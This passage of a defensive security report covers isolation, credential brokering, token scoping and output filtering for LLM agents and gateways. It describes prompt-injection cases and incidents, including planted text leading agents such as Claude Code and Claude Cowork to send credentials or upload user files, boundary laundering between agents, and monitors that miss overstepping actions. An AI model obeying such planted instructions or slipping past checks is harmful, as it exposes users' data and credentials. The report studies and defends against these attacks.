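Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) turned the pattern into a working system. Suppose an employee of the support company asks an agent to email a return label to the address in a customer's last message. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

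1. The planning model reads the request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the message, finds the address and sends the label.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. It stores the message as a variable, and the planning model never sees the contents.
3. The interpreter gives the message to the quarantined model and asks for an email address in a fixed format.
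4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value of where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the operator's policies and allows or refuses the call.

If the message also says "send me the customer list", nothing happens, because no step in the program sends a customer list.

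The first three steps make up the dual-model pattern. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why they aren't enough. A planted instruction can't change the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the agent will then send the label to the wrong person while following the plan exactly. The last two steps are meant to catch this. For example, the operator could have a policy that refuses any address that isn't in the customer's account.

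Planted text can still determine which of the plan's existing branches the program follows. For example, if the program notifies a manager whenever a message is a complaint, the writer of the message can trigger or avoid the notification.

#### How many attacks it stops

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on systems where one agent delegates work to several others. They adapted AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking, chat and travel tasks with instructions planted in the material the agents read. They ran each model on 949 attacked tasks under each arrangement.

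| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With CaMeL also between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers ran CaMeL without policies, so the table shows how well it protects the plan. The table provides little evidence about attacks that only change a value, such as the wrong address in the example.

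Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking the zero for GPT-5.5 without any protection as a sign that isolation is becoming unnecessary, because the test uses a fixed set of attacks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a contest with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 leading models obeyed planted instructions, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at the lowest rate, a persistent attacker would succeed about once in 200 attempts.

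#### What it costs in usefulness

On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about managing industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Most of the failures occurred because CaMeL has to write its plan before reading any data. An ordinary agent that learns from a customer's message that an order arrived in two parcels can decide to look up the second one, but an agent running CaMeL can do so only if its plan allowed for it. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add this to the tool descriptions.

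CaMeL completes fewer tasks with its policies turned on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that it then completed only 18 of 48 tasks with either of the two models tested, because the policies made many tasks impossible. A competing design in the same paper completed about twice as many, though its developers ran the comparison. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, but the newer measurements don't support this, at least for CaMeL with its full protection on.

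An operator can avoid much of this loss by using isolation for repetitive work. CaMeL does badly when a task changes unexpectedly, but a monitor carries out the same few steps on every claim. The company's programmers could write the plan once, test it and do without a planning model.

#### When one agent passes text to another

The remaining successes in the table had a common cause, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call *boundary laundering*. They demonstrated it with three agents, each running CaMeL. One could read a database of job applicants, one could send messages, and one coordinated the other two. The user asked the agents to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

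The first two agents correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted. But the coordinating agent wrote the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats whatever it receives from the coordinator as its user's instructions, so its planning model read the planted text and added a step that emailed the data out.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove more generally that if a system has more than one agent and any tool that returns untrusted text, some request will let that text change an agent's plan, even if each agent is secure on its own. The proof assumes only that agents can return a tool's result and use it in a later call.

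Their remedy splits each request between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instructions, and the receiving agent's planning model can't see the data. This stopped every attack in the test and lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models. However, the interpreter can fail to detect that a value depends on untrusted data when the dependence comes from which branch the program took.

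If the support company ever lets an agent act on its nightly summary, the summary has to arrive as data, however harmless it looks.

### A checker that sees only the proposed action

A company can also leave the main agent exposed to outside text and isolate the model that approves its actions. Google uses this arrangement in Chrome, where Gemini can carry out tasks on websites. According to Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, the planning model reads web pages and is therefore inherently vulnerable to planted instructions. A separate model, the *User Alignment Critic*, reviews each action it proposes:

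1. The planning model reads the page and proposes an action, such as adding a shirt to the shopping cart.
2. The critic receives a description of the action, but not the page's unfiltered content.
3. It judges whether the action serves the user's goal, and approves or rejects it.
4. If the critic rejects the action, the planning model gets feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, it can return control to the user.

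Text on a web page can't reach the critic directly, but it can influence the planning model that proposes the action, so an attacker may be able to get a harmful action described as harmless. The protection is weaker when more of the description is in the planning model's own words. A paragraph justifying the action leaves much more room for persuasion than a description consisting of a web address, a type of action and an amount.

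Google Cloud says the critic instantly vetoes an action if an attack tries to hijack the agent, but the Chrome team describes the critic only as one layer among several. Chrome also asks the user to confirm purchases and messages, and Google offers up to $20,000 for demonstrated breaches of these boundaries. Parker doesn't report how many attacks the critic misses or how many legitimate actions it blocks, so its effectiveness is hard to compare with CaMeL's.

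The support company could use this design for refunds. The assistant would talk to the customer and propose a payment, and the checking model would see the order number, amount, customer's account history and reason code, but none of the conversation.

### One customer at a time

The third design has the monitor read each conversation in a separate call, so an instruction planted in one cannot expose the others. If the nightly summarizer reads 200 conversations in one call, one planted instruction could expose the other 199.

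To separate customers properly, the gateway has to control what the monitor receives:

1. The gateway identifies the customer from their login, not from anything written in the conversation.
2. It starts the monitor with an empty context and gives it only that customer's conversation.
3. If the monitor needs to look something up, the gateway gives it access to that customer's records alone.
4. The gateway stores the verdict with that customer's records and discards the context.

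The first step matters because planted text can easily contain someone else's name or account number, which would let the attacker choose the victim if the monitor selected whose records to open. When the gateway selects them, a planted instruction can at worst reveal the attacker's own records to the attacker.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) treats each website as a separate zone whose private data browsers are supposed to keep away from other sites. An AI agent that reads several sites in one session can undo this separation. Chrome's design therefore limits the agent to websites relevant to its task, with one list of sites it may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A checking function that never sees web content decides which sites to add to the lists. Parker notes that the initial version used only the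 second list.

Anything the monitor stores between claims can break the separation. If the company lets the monitor save notes about new kinds of fraud and read them before each claim, one customer's planted sentence could end up in the context of every later claim. This is why Lampson required a confined program to have no memory, and Peters-Gill and colleagues give a similar warning about agents that keep their history between calls. Shared caches can also leak information across the boundary, as the section on timing explains.

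Checking each conversation separately takes some extra computing time. If the monitor's instructions take 1,000 tokens, checking 50,000 conversations one at a time means processing 50 million tokens of instructions, compared with 250,000 tokens if the conversations are checked in batches of 200. Prompt caching would avoid most of the extra work.

Separating customers' data also hides fraud that is visible only across accounts, such as five customers who claim refunds for parcels sent to one address. Ordinary software can count these cases and tell the monitor that four other accounts used the address this month, without revealing who owns them. This falls slightly short of noninterference because the verdict now depends on other customers' data, but it exposes much less than letting the monitor read their conversations.

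### Isolating a gateway from its own operator

These designs all assume that the gateway's operator is trustworthy. AEGIS, the gateway that Xie and colleagues built, avoids this assumption by keeping the plain text inside an *enclave*, where the operator can't read it.

An enclave is useful to a customer only if the customer can tell what is running inside it. In a process called *attestation*, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the loaded program, called a *measurement*, and signs a document containing it. Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is trustworthy, so somebody also has to read the source code and confirm that building it produces the same measurement.

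A request passes through AEGIS as follows:

1. Before using the gateway, the customer or a tool working for them audits the published source code, builds the program and records its measurement. The operator must also have entered that release in a public log, so it can't quietly show different customers different versions.
2. A small program on the customer's side connects to the enclave and asks for its signed document. The document must contain the expected measurement, a fresh random number and the certificate of the current connection. If anything is wrong, the program sends nothing.
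3. The customer's encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, which decrypts the request.
4. The enclave passes the customer's gateway credential to the host, the ordinary machine that the operator controls. The host checks the account, chooses a provider and returns a provider key. It never receives the text.
5. The enclave looks up the provider's address in a list built into its own program and sends the request there unchanged.
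6. The reply returns unchanged through the enclave. The host receives the number of tokens used, the status and the time taken, so it can bill the customer.

The customer checks the enclave before sending anything private, because a later check would reveal an untrustworthy gateway only after it had received the text.

The built-in address list prevents the host from redirecting a conversation to its own server. It would also prevent the kind of flaw that let LiteLLM's users redirect provider keys, because neither the caller nor the host can supply an address.

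#### Tests and speed

Xie and colleagues tested the four kinds of attack listed in the section on commercial gateways. All four succeeded against an ordinary gateway, but AEGIS blocked them all. The researchers also recorded the traffic on the host during a live conversation and found only encrypted data.

Customers have to trust 851 lines of code. To test whether someone could realistically audit that code, the researchers planted ten security faults and asked two AI coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither raised a false alarm about the clean version. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the faults, and a dishonest operator would try harder to hide one.

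AEGIS adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, about two more than the 3.7 added by the same relay without an enclave. The total delay rises to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for a four-megabyte request, and opening a new session takes another 12. Calls to the real model services took about a second, so few users would notice the delay on ordinary text.

#### What AEGIS doesn't protect

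The model company still receives the text, and AEGIS assumes that the company and its model are honest. The enclave can't stop the company from reselling the work or storing the conversation. The threat model also excludes physical attacks on the processor and attacks that infer an enclave's contents from how the hardware behaves. Researchers have broken other enclaves with such attacks.

The host keeps the provider keys, so an intruder who takes over the operator's machine could steal them. The intruder could learn about the conversations only from the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages. But Xie and colleagues warn that the sizes of a streamed reply's pieces can be enough to reconstruct some of its text, and that an operator is better placed to do this than a distant eavesdropper. They suggest having the enclave pad the messages, since the host couldn't turn the padding off, but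 they haven't built this.

The AEGIS relay also doesn't mask card numbers, translate between companies' formats or run a monitor, which are some of the reasons to have a gateway. An operator could put these functions in the enclave, but customers would then have far more code to audit and would have to audit it again whenever it changed. The support company could instead run its monitor on a machine it controls, before the text reaches the gateway.

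#### Other attested gateways

Several other products also use enclaves, with different compromises:

| Design | What the enclave contains | When the client checks it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGradient, RedPill and Phala | A gateway that also processes the requests | After sending the request | More code to trust, and a late check |
| Attested model services | The whole service, including the model | Before sending | The customer has to use the models that the service hosts |
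| AEGIS | A relay that changes nothing | Before sending | The model company still sees the text |

The comparison comes from Xie and colleagues, who have an interest in the result. They examined OpenGradient's gateway more closely than the others in the top row. AEGIS has 1,236 lines of trusted code and OpenGradient's gateway has 10,434, by a broader counting method than the one that gives 851 lines. But OpenGradient's gateway supports more providers and gives customers signed receipts that they can check later. It can also hide which customer sent a request, which AEGIS doesn't attempt.

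A customer that can use an attested model service gets stronger protection, because nobody outside the enclave handles the text. OpenAI's planned Private Inference appears to be one such service. AEGIS is more useful to a customer that wants to choose among ordinary model companies without trusting the gateway that connects it to them.

### Does a monitor that sees less judge worse?

The main objection to isolation is that a monitor needs context to make good decisions. For example, a monitor without access to the conversation may refuse a valid refund because it has no record that the customer returned the parcel.

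*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that let an AI agent make payments only to approved recipients. On a small set of banking tasks with no attack, the share completed fell from 100% to 80% because the gateway blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. Under attack, the gateway blocked seven tool calls that the attacker wanted, but the two models tested had already resisted all the attacks without it, so its measured effect was fewer completed tasks.

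KAIROS, a system from Hempel and colleagues, is a stronger example. It runs an agent inside a virtual machine and intercepts everything the agent tries to write or send. Fixed rules decide the clear cases. In a strict version that refuses everything else, agents completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. The full version holds doubtful actions, lets the agent continue on a temporary copy, and then shows the record to a judging model. With this version, agents completed 85.1% of tasks, about the same as with no protection.

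In one KAIROS example, a planted guide tells a programming agent to install a script that runs whenever the programmer saves a version of the code. Many projects use such scripts, so the request doesn't look suspicious. KAIROS holds the change and lets the agent continue on a copy. When the script runs, it tries to send out a private key, which gives the judge good reason to discard the change. A checker that saw only the request to install the script would have had to guess whether it was harmful.

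The extra context did not measurably weaken security. Attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time with the full version, compared with 47.0% for an unprotected agent. The strict version did no better. But the judge reads untrusted text and can itself be deceived. KAIROS limits the damage by letting the judge decide only the cases that the fixed rules leave open.

Parker makes the opposite argument for Chrome's critic, which has less context but also "a simpler job", since it only has to approve or reject an action. This is plausible when the action's description contains the facts that matter. A model doesn't need to read a conversation to detect that a $900 refund is going to an account opened yesterday. Google has published no results showing how often the missing context matters.

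The objection is weaker against isolation in general than against any one design, because isolation doesn't require every model to see less of the claim. A model can read the whole conversation without risking disclosure if it has no private rules and no access to other customers' records. The company only has to ensure that no model with access to both the stranger's text and the secrets can write freely.

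### How the support company could use these designs

The company could split its fraud monitor into two models, a reader and a judge. The reader receives the customer's conversation but not the fraud rules. It fills in a short form with fixed choices, such as whether the item was late, damaged or missing, and whether the customer offered to return it. The gateway adds facts from the company's own records, including the age of the account and the number of earlier claims. The judge receives the rules and the completed form, but none of the customer's words, and returns "pay", "refuse" or "refer to staff".

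A customer can still plant an instruction that makes the reader report a working kettle as broken, but this gains them little because they could get the same result by lying about the kettle. They can't tell the judge to quote its rules, because the form has nowhere to put such a request. This separates outside text from private material, and disclosure depends on the two being connected.

This works only if the form is strict. A box for "other comments" would pass the customer's words straight to the judge. The gateway should also reject any answer that isn't on the list of allowed answers, instead of relying on the reader to stay within it.

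The company would lose some accuracy because a rule that depends on wording, such as one that flags complaints copied from an online forum, doesn't fit into a few fixed choices. Ordinary software could compare the text with known examples and add "matches a known complaint: yes" to the form. For claims that fit none of the choices, the reader can select "unclear", and a staff member can read the conversation.

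Before replacing its current monitor with the divided one, the company could run both on several thousand old claims whose outcomes it knows. If the divided monitor missed 3% more of the fraudulent claims, for example, the company could compare that loss with the value of keeping its rules separate from customers' text. It should repeat the test with instructions planted in some of the claims, since a monitor that is more accurate on honest text may still be easier to deceive.

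## Minimal privilege: limiting what a stolen credential can do

Isolation keeps the fraud rules away from customers' text, but the support company's programs still need credentials to call models, look up orders and pay refunds. *Minimal privilege*, also called least privilege, limits the damage if somebody steals or misuses one of those credentials. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle in 1975 that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

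An operator applying minimal privilege has to decide what a program can read, what it can do, and for how long. A strict limit on one doesn't make up for a loose limit on another. For example, a key that can only read orders but never expires could give a thief every new order for years.

| Program | What it needs to read | What it needs to do | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant | The orders of the customer who is logged in | Propose a refund | Until the conversation ends |
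| Fraud judge | The rules and one completed form | Return one of three verdicts | One call |
| Nightly summarizer | The day's conversations, one at a time | Write a summary | Until the summary is finished |

AI agents rarely have such tight limits. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent can typically call all its tools, even those the current task doesn't need. A developer knows an ordinary program's job in advance and can list what it needs, but doesn't know which of many jobs the next user will ask a language model to do.

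*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes limits at five levels: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what values go into the call, how much of the result the model gets back, and how much authority it can pass to another agent. Hiding unneeded tools does little good if, for example, a refund tool that the model can still see accepts any amount for any order.

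### How a model can use a key without seeing it

In *credential brokering*, a separate program called a broker keeps the key and makes the call for the model:

1. The assistant asks for an action, such as looking up order 5518. Its request names the order system but contains no key.
2. The broker, which runs outside the assistant's environment, checks who is asking and whether its rules allow the request.
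3. It takes the order system's key from protected storage and adds it to the request.
4. It sends the request to the address registered for that key, and refuses to send the key anywhere else.
5. It returns the result to the assistant without the key.

The key never enters the model's context, so a customer can't get the model to repeat it, and it can't end up in the prompt log.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker made by their employer, Corvic AI. On 27 September 2026, they ran code inside the product's sandbox, where an agent's code would run, and looked for the keys it was meant to hide. They made 16 checks and wrote down the expected result of each beforehand. All 16 came out as expected:

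- A request to the code-hosting service GitHub succeeded, although the code had supplied no key.
- The code found no key in its 20 environment variables or in 12 places where programs often store credentials.
- Three outside services that repeat back whatever they receive showed no key.
- OpenAI's service rejected requests for lack of a key, so the broker hadn't sent it GitHub's.
- The addresses from which cloud machines collect their own credentials didn't respond.

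The broker failed to connect to FRED, an economic data service, because it put the key in the wrong part of the request. Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connection worked separately from whether it was secure, so this failure isn't among the 16 results. The failure leaves GitHub as the only direct evidence that the broker could use a key while hiding it.

The researchers acknowledge that 16 checks are too few to estimate how often the broker would fail. They did not test redirected requests or an attacker who controls a permitted destination. They searched for the usual key patterns, so they could have missed a key in an unfamiliar format. They didn't verify how the product encrypts keys or separates its customers. The test is reasonable evidence that ordinary code in the sandbox can't find the key, but it provides little evidence about whether a skilled attacker could.

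### Brokers in use

Anthropic uses a broker in the web version of Claude Code to protect users' credentials for git, the tool programmers use to update their code repositories. Anyone with these credentials can change the code. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the credentials never enter the sandbox where Claude works. Claude's git program instead has a limited credential that only Anthropic's proxy accepts. The proxy checks this credential and the requested change, including whether it goes to the permitted branch (a separate line of work in the repository). It then attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

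*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a group of AI agents in healthcare. An audit had found keys scattered across settings files, some of which every user of the machine could read. The new design puts a broker beside each agent and keeps keys out of the agent's container. The broker also limits the number, size and destinations of requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the broker, but can't take the keys and use them elsewhere.

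A broker still holds valuable keys. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment lists LiteLLM among the programs that can add credentials to an agent's requests, so an operator who follows the guide could end up with a broker that has had all the flaws described in the section on credentials. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is to minimize the machinery that many users share and depend on. Running a separate broker for each application follows this principle if each broker holds only its own application's keys, since copying every key to every broker would give attackers more places to steal them.

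### Narrow, short-lived and bound tokens

A *token* is a credential that a service issues for limited use. Its *scope* lists what it permits, such as reading orders but not changing them. If the scope is too narrow, the service can report the missing permission to the application, which can then request a broader token.

This works less well if the service doesn't specify which permissions it requires. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting models to tools, then tells the application to request every permission the service lists. The list is supposed to contain only basic permissions, but a careless developer could include them all. Permissions also tend to accumulate during long tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, says the protocol's July 2026 version tells applications to keep the permissions they already requested when they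 ask for more. A task that began by reading orders and later needed to issue a refund would finish with a token that allows both.

Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a token. If nobody notices the theft, a token stolen at a random moment stays valid for half its lifetime on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day token and five minutes for a ten-minute one. The thieves in Dragos's experiment tested some keys within hours, so ten-minute tokens would often have expired first. But an intruder who stays inside an application can collect each new token as it arrives.

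To get new tokens during a long task, an application often uses a *refresh token*, which lasts longer and is therefore more useful to a thief. The protocol requires the issuing service to regularly replace refresh tokens held by applications that can't store a secret securely, such as programs on users' own computers. If each refresh token works only once, a second attempt to use it is a sign of theft.

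A service can also bind a token to one client, so that it works only for the program that received it. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), the broker signs each token and names the agent that may use it. An agent can give another agent a narrower token, but not a broader one:

permissions of the new token ⊆ permissions of the original

The researchers ran four attacks, including token theft and an agent trying to gain extra permissions. All four succeeded on an ordinary system, but the broker blocked them. The broker is about 160 lines of code and makes its decisions without calling a model, so attackers have no model to deceive in it. However, the researchers both built the broker and chose the attacks. An agent that an attacker fully controls could also still use whatever permissions its own token gave it.

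*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping an agent's key in hardware, so that the agent can use the key but not copy it. The design extends passkeys, which replace people's passwords with keys stored on a phone or computer.

### The rule against passing a token onward

Suppose the support assistant uses an order tool to locate a parcel, and the tool has to query the delivery company. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the tool from forwarding the token it received from the assistant. The tool must use a separate token issued by the delivery company's own system. Each service must also reject any token that wasn't issued for it, and an application must name the intended service when it requests a token.

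Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes several risks of having both services accept the same token. A thief who broke into either service could use the token at the other. The assistant could also contact the delivery company directly, avoiding the order tool's limits and checks. The delivery company's records might show the wrong program as the source of a request, which would make a theft harder to investigate.

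The rule restricts where a token works but not who can use it, so a thief can still use a stolen token at the service it was meant for. Under the November 2025 version, authorization is optional, and tools that run as local programs should read credentials from the environment, which is the first place the intruder looked in the LiteLLM break-in that Microsoft investigated.

The developer peteski22 (2025), in *MCP's identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality*, objects that the June 2025 version of the protocol forbids forwarding tokens without providing a standard way to log in to the next service, and that even official tools can't follow the advice. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes the July 2026 version as a decisive tightening of security. That version says a tool may obtain its own token from the next service, but still leaves much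 of this arrangement to developers.

The reasons for the rule still hold despite this objection, but the objection makes one bad workaround more likely. A developer might give the order tool a single powerful key for all customers' parcels. This complies with the rule, but the tool must then check for itself which parcels each customer may ask about, and it becomes a confused deputy if it gets this wrong.

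### What a $200 cap limits

The support company gives the assistant a virtual key with a monthly cap of $200. A thief who steals the key from the application can spend at most $200 before the cap resets. If it resets *r* times before the company cancels the key, the most the thief can spend is

$200 × (*r* + 1)

LiteLLM's *Budget Reset Times and Timezones* states that monthly budgets reset at midnight on the first of the month. Someone who stole the key on the evening of 31 March could therefore spend $200 before midnight and another $200 just after. The true limit is slightly higher, because LiteLLM rejects requests only once the key has gone over its budget.

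Legitimate use also counts toward the cap. If the assistant has already spent $150 this month, the thief can spend only about $50. Once that is gone, the assistant stops working for everyone until the company raises the cap or issues a new key.

A stolen provider key exposes the whole account. If the model company lets the support company spend $20,000 a month, the thief could spend all of it, 100 times as much as with the virtual key. Every application that depends on the account could then stop working.

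Virtual keys therefore limit the damage from a key stolen from an application, but not from a break-in at the gateway, where an intruder can take the provider keys. The gateway also needs a working database to enforce its budgets. According to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, if an operator sets an overall budget without connecting a database, the software logs one warning at startup and continues to answer requests past the limit.

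A spending cap does little to protect private records, because a thief could download thousands of orders for a few cents. The company should limit which records each credential can open and how many it can open in an hour.

### What a deceived model can still do

Brokering prevents anyone from stealing a key from the model, because the model doesn't have it. Two incidents at Anthropic show that this solves only part of the problem.

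Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 security exercise. A researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but told it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts with the same prompt. Brokering would have prevented this theft by keeping the credentials off the machine where Claude was working.

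The other incident involved Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs inside a virtual machine, while the user's credentials stay outside it. An outside researcher put a file in the user's work folder that contained hidden instructions and a key to the researcher's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own address, which Cowork needs to work. The attack took the user's files without stealing any of the user's credentials.

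Anthropic fixed this by changing the proxy to accept only requests that carry the token issued for that session. More generally, permission to contact an address includes permission to use everything available there, including features the operator hadn't considered.

A broker prevents theft of the key, but a deceived model can do similar harm with a key it never sees. If a customer persuades the support assistant to refund the wrong order, the broker attaches the payment system's key and makes the payment. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding a broker, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but that for an agent with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but they match how the broker works.

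The company can require a person to approve each action, a kind of rule that Saltzer and Schroeder call a *prescript*. It makes someone consider whether access is needed before granting it. However, Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. An automatic mode, in which another model approves the safer commands, blocked 0.4% of harmless commands but missed about 17% of the actions in which Claude exceeded its instructions.

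Approval works better when only a few important actions require it. If the support company pays 1,000 refunds a day and each takes a minute to review, checking them all would take almost 17 hours of staff time. If 3% are above $200, checking only those would take half an hour.

A per-action policy can handle most of the rest without a person or a model. Before paying a refund, the broker could confirm that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the amount is no more than they paid, and that nobody has refunded it already. A dishonest customer could still get a refund for a kettle that works, but not for someone else's order. Strict policies also block honest requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring these wrong refusals, the delay, and the work for users, as well as the number of attacks stopped.

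An audit can reveal misuse after it happens, but a harmful action may look normal in the records. Anthropic notes that when planted text leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized call. An audit will reveal more if each application has its own identity and the broker records what the application requested and which rule allowed it. In Cowork, each session has its own limited token, which can be revoked without affecting the user's token.

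### Microsoft's advice and what it costs

After the LiteLLM break-in, Microsoft advised applying minimal privilege to the gateway itself. The drawbacks in the table are based partly on how gateways work and partly on Anthropic's deployment guide.

| Microsoft's advice | What it limits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Give each team a virtual key with a spending limit | Theft from one application | A database to run, and applications that stop when they reach the limit |
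| Keep provider keys in a managed secret store | Theft from settings and environment variables | Another service to pay for, which the gateway needs to reach |
| Run the gateway under its own account and restrict its database permissions | What an intruder can reach from the gateway | Testing after upgrades, which may need new permissions |
| Put the database and management pages on a private network | Attacks from the internet | Administrators need a secure connection to that network |
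| Block outgoing connections except to approved addresses | Sending stolen data out and downloading more tools | Every new model company or logging service needs an entry |

Restricting the gateway's database permissions would do little to protect the tables of models and virtual keys that the intruder copied, because the gateway has to read both to do its work. The restriction would protect any other records on the same database server.

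The outgoing block would probably have been more effective in that case. The intruder's code had three ways to send the stolen secrets, but all of them made web requests to the intruder's own server, so the block could have stopped all three. An intruder can also hide small amounts of data in the lookups that turn web names into network addresses, so Microsoft recommends filtering and logging those too. Even then, an intruder could still send the secrets to their own account at an approved model company, as the Cowork incident shows.

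To catch that, the company would need a proxy that decrypts outgoing traffic and checks which account each request uses. It would have to install the proxy's certificate on the gateway's machine and find any program that ignores the proxy settings. The proxy would also handle every customer's conversation in plain text, so the company would have one more system to protect. A firewall that checks only the destination's name avoids this exposure, though some programs can disguise where they are connecting.

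The support company could start with the private network, the caps and the list of approved addresses, which need only a few settings and some maintenance. It could leave out the decrypting proxy unless its staff have time to protect it as carefully as they protect the gateway.

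## Output filtering: how much an answer can reveal and what filters catch

The support company's fraud judge can return only "pay", "refuse" or "refer to staff", but a customer still learns something from each verdict. The company can't remove this leak, because giving verdicts is the judge's job. However, the company can work out how large the leak could be at worst and check replies before customers receive them.

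### The most that one reply can reveal

*Quantitative information flow* is the study of how much a program's output reveals about a secret. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, measures the leak by how much the output improves an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. If a system can return *N* different answers, then

chance after one reply ≤ *N* × chance before it

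This is because the attacker could write down in advance the best guess to make after each of the *N* possible answers. No guess on that list can be likelier than the attacker's best original guess, so the chance that the secret is on the list is at most *N* times the chance that the original guess is right.

Multiplying the chance by *N* is the same as revealing log₂ *N* bits, so a yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit. Over *q* answers, the limit is *q* × log₂ *N* bits, even if the attacker chooses each question after reading the previous answer.

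Suppose a monitor's context contains a random 256-bit key. The table shows how many replies an attacker would need to be sure of learning all of it.

| What the monitor returns | Possible replies | Most bits per reply | Replies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | At least 256 |
| Pay, refuse or refer to staff | 3 | 1.58 | At least 162 |
| A whole-number score from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.66 | At least 39 |
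| 200 tokens of text, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 3,322 | 1 |

In the last row, 16 tokens would be enough to reveal the whole key. An attacker could also recover the key from a partial leak, because after 246 yes-or-no replies, as few as 1,024 possible keys could remain, and the attacker could try them all.

### Why real leaks are usually smaller

The limit assumes that every reply is as useful to the attacker as possible. For that to happen, the attacker would have to trick the monitor into answering questions about the key, and the monitor would have to read the key correctly each time. An ordinary verdict on a broken kettle depends on the claim and the rules, so it reveals nothing about a key in the same context.

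How much an attacker learns also depends on the type of question. Smith compares two ways of testing a guess at a secret. A password check reveals only whether the guess is right, so *k* checks can distinguish at most *k* + 1 cases. If the system instead reveals whether the secret is larger or smaller than the guess, *k* questions can distinguish 2ᵏ cases. Each test leaks at most one bit, but 256 password checks would barely help an attacker find a random 256-bit key, while 256 larger-or-smaller questions would find it.

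Measured attacks on free text also fall well short of the limit. *Spore* (2026), which describes a way to extract private information from language models, reports extracting 1 to 1.5 bits per query from GPT-5.4. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) tested attacks on seven models, including attempts to extract private prompts. Attackers who saw only the models' answers needed about a thousand queries to succeed.

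Those figures are averages, which are a poor guide to the worst case. Smith gives the example of a program that prints its whole secret if the secret is a multiple of eight, and otherwise always prints the same number. By the usual average measure, about seven-eighths of the information stays hidden, yet an attacker learns the entire secret one time in eight. A model that writes free text can similarly refuse most requests for its prompt and then repeat it in full.

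An operator using the limit also has to count everything the attacker can observe. If a yes-or-no monitor sometimes returns an error message, it has three possible answers, and noticeable differences in response time add more.

### Short and guessable secrets

A limit of one bit per reply protects a random key because there are so many possible keys. But a four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, so 14 yes-or-no answers could be enough to identify it. A single verdict could reveal whether the company suspects a particular customer of fraud, because that is only one bit of information.

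A long secret can be just as exposed if it is easy to guess. Suppose one customer in 100 uses the same popular password. Before getting any answers, an attacker has a 1% chance of guessing a customer's password, and each yes-or-no answer could double that chance. After seven answers, the formula allows a chance of up to 100%, however long the password is.

Much of the support company's data is of this kind, including refund thresholds, postcodes and whether a customer mentioned an illness. A narrow reply format therefore protects keys well but personal details much less well, so the company has to keep those details out of the monitor's context.

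### What filters look for

An *output filter* checks a reply before the gateway releases it. The company can choose among several kinds:

| Filter | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret scanner | Looks for strings in the format of known types of key | Most passwords and personal details have no fixed format |
| Exact match | Looks for pieces of the protected text | The filter needs a copy of the text |
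| Approximate match | Measures how similar the reply is to the protected text | A small leak may fall below the threshold |
| Second model | Reads the reply and judges whether it gives away a secret | The reply may contain instructions that deceive the model |
| Fixed format | Rejects anything that isn't on a list of permitted answers | The system can't explain itself |

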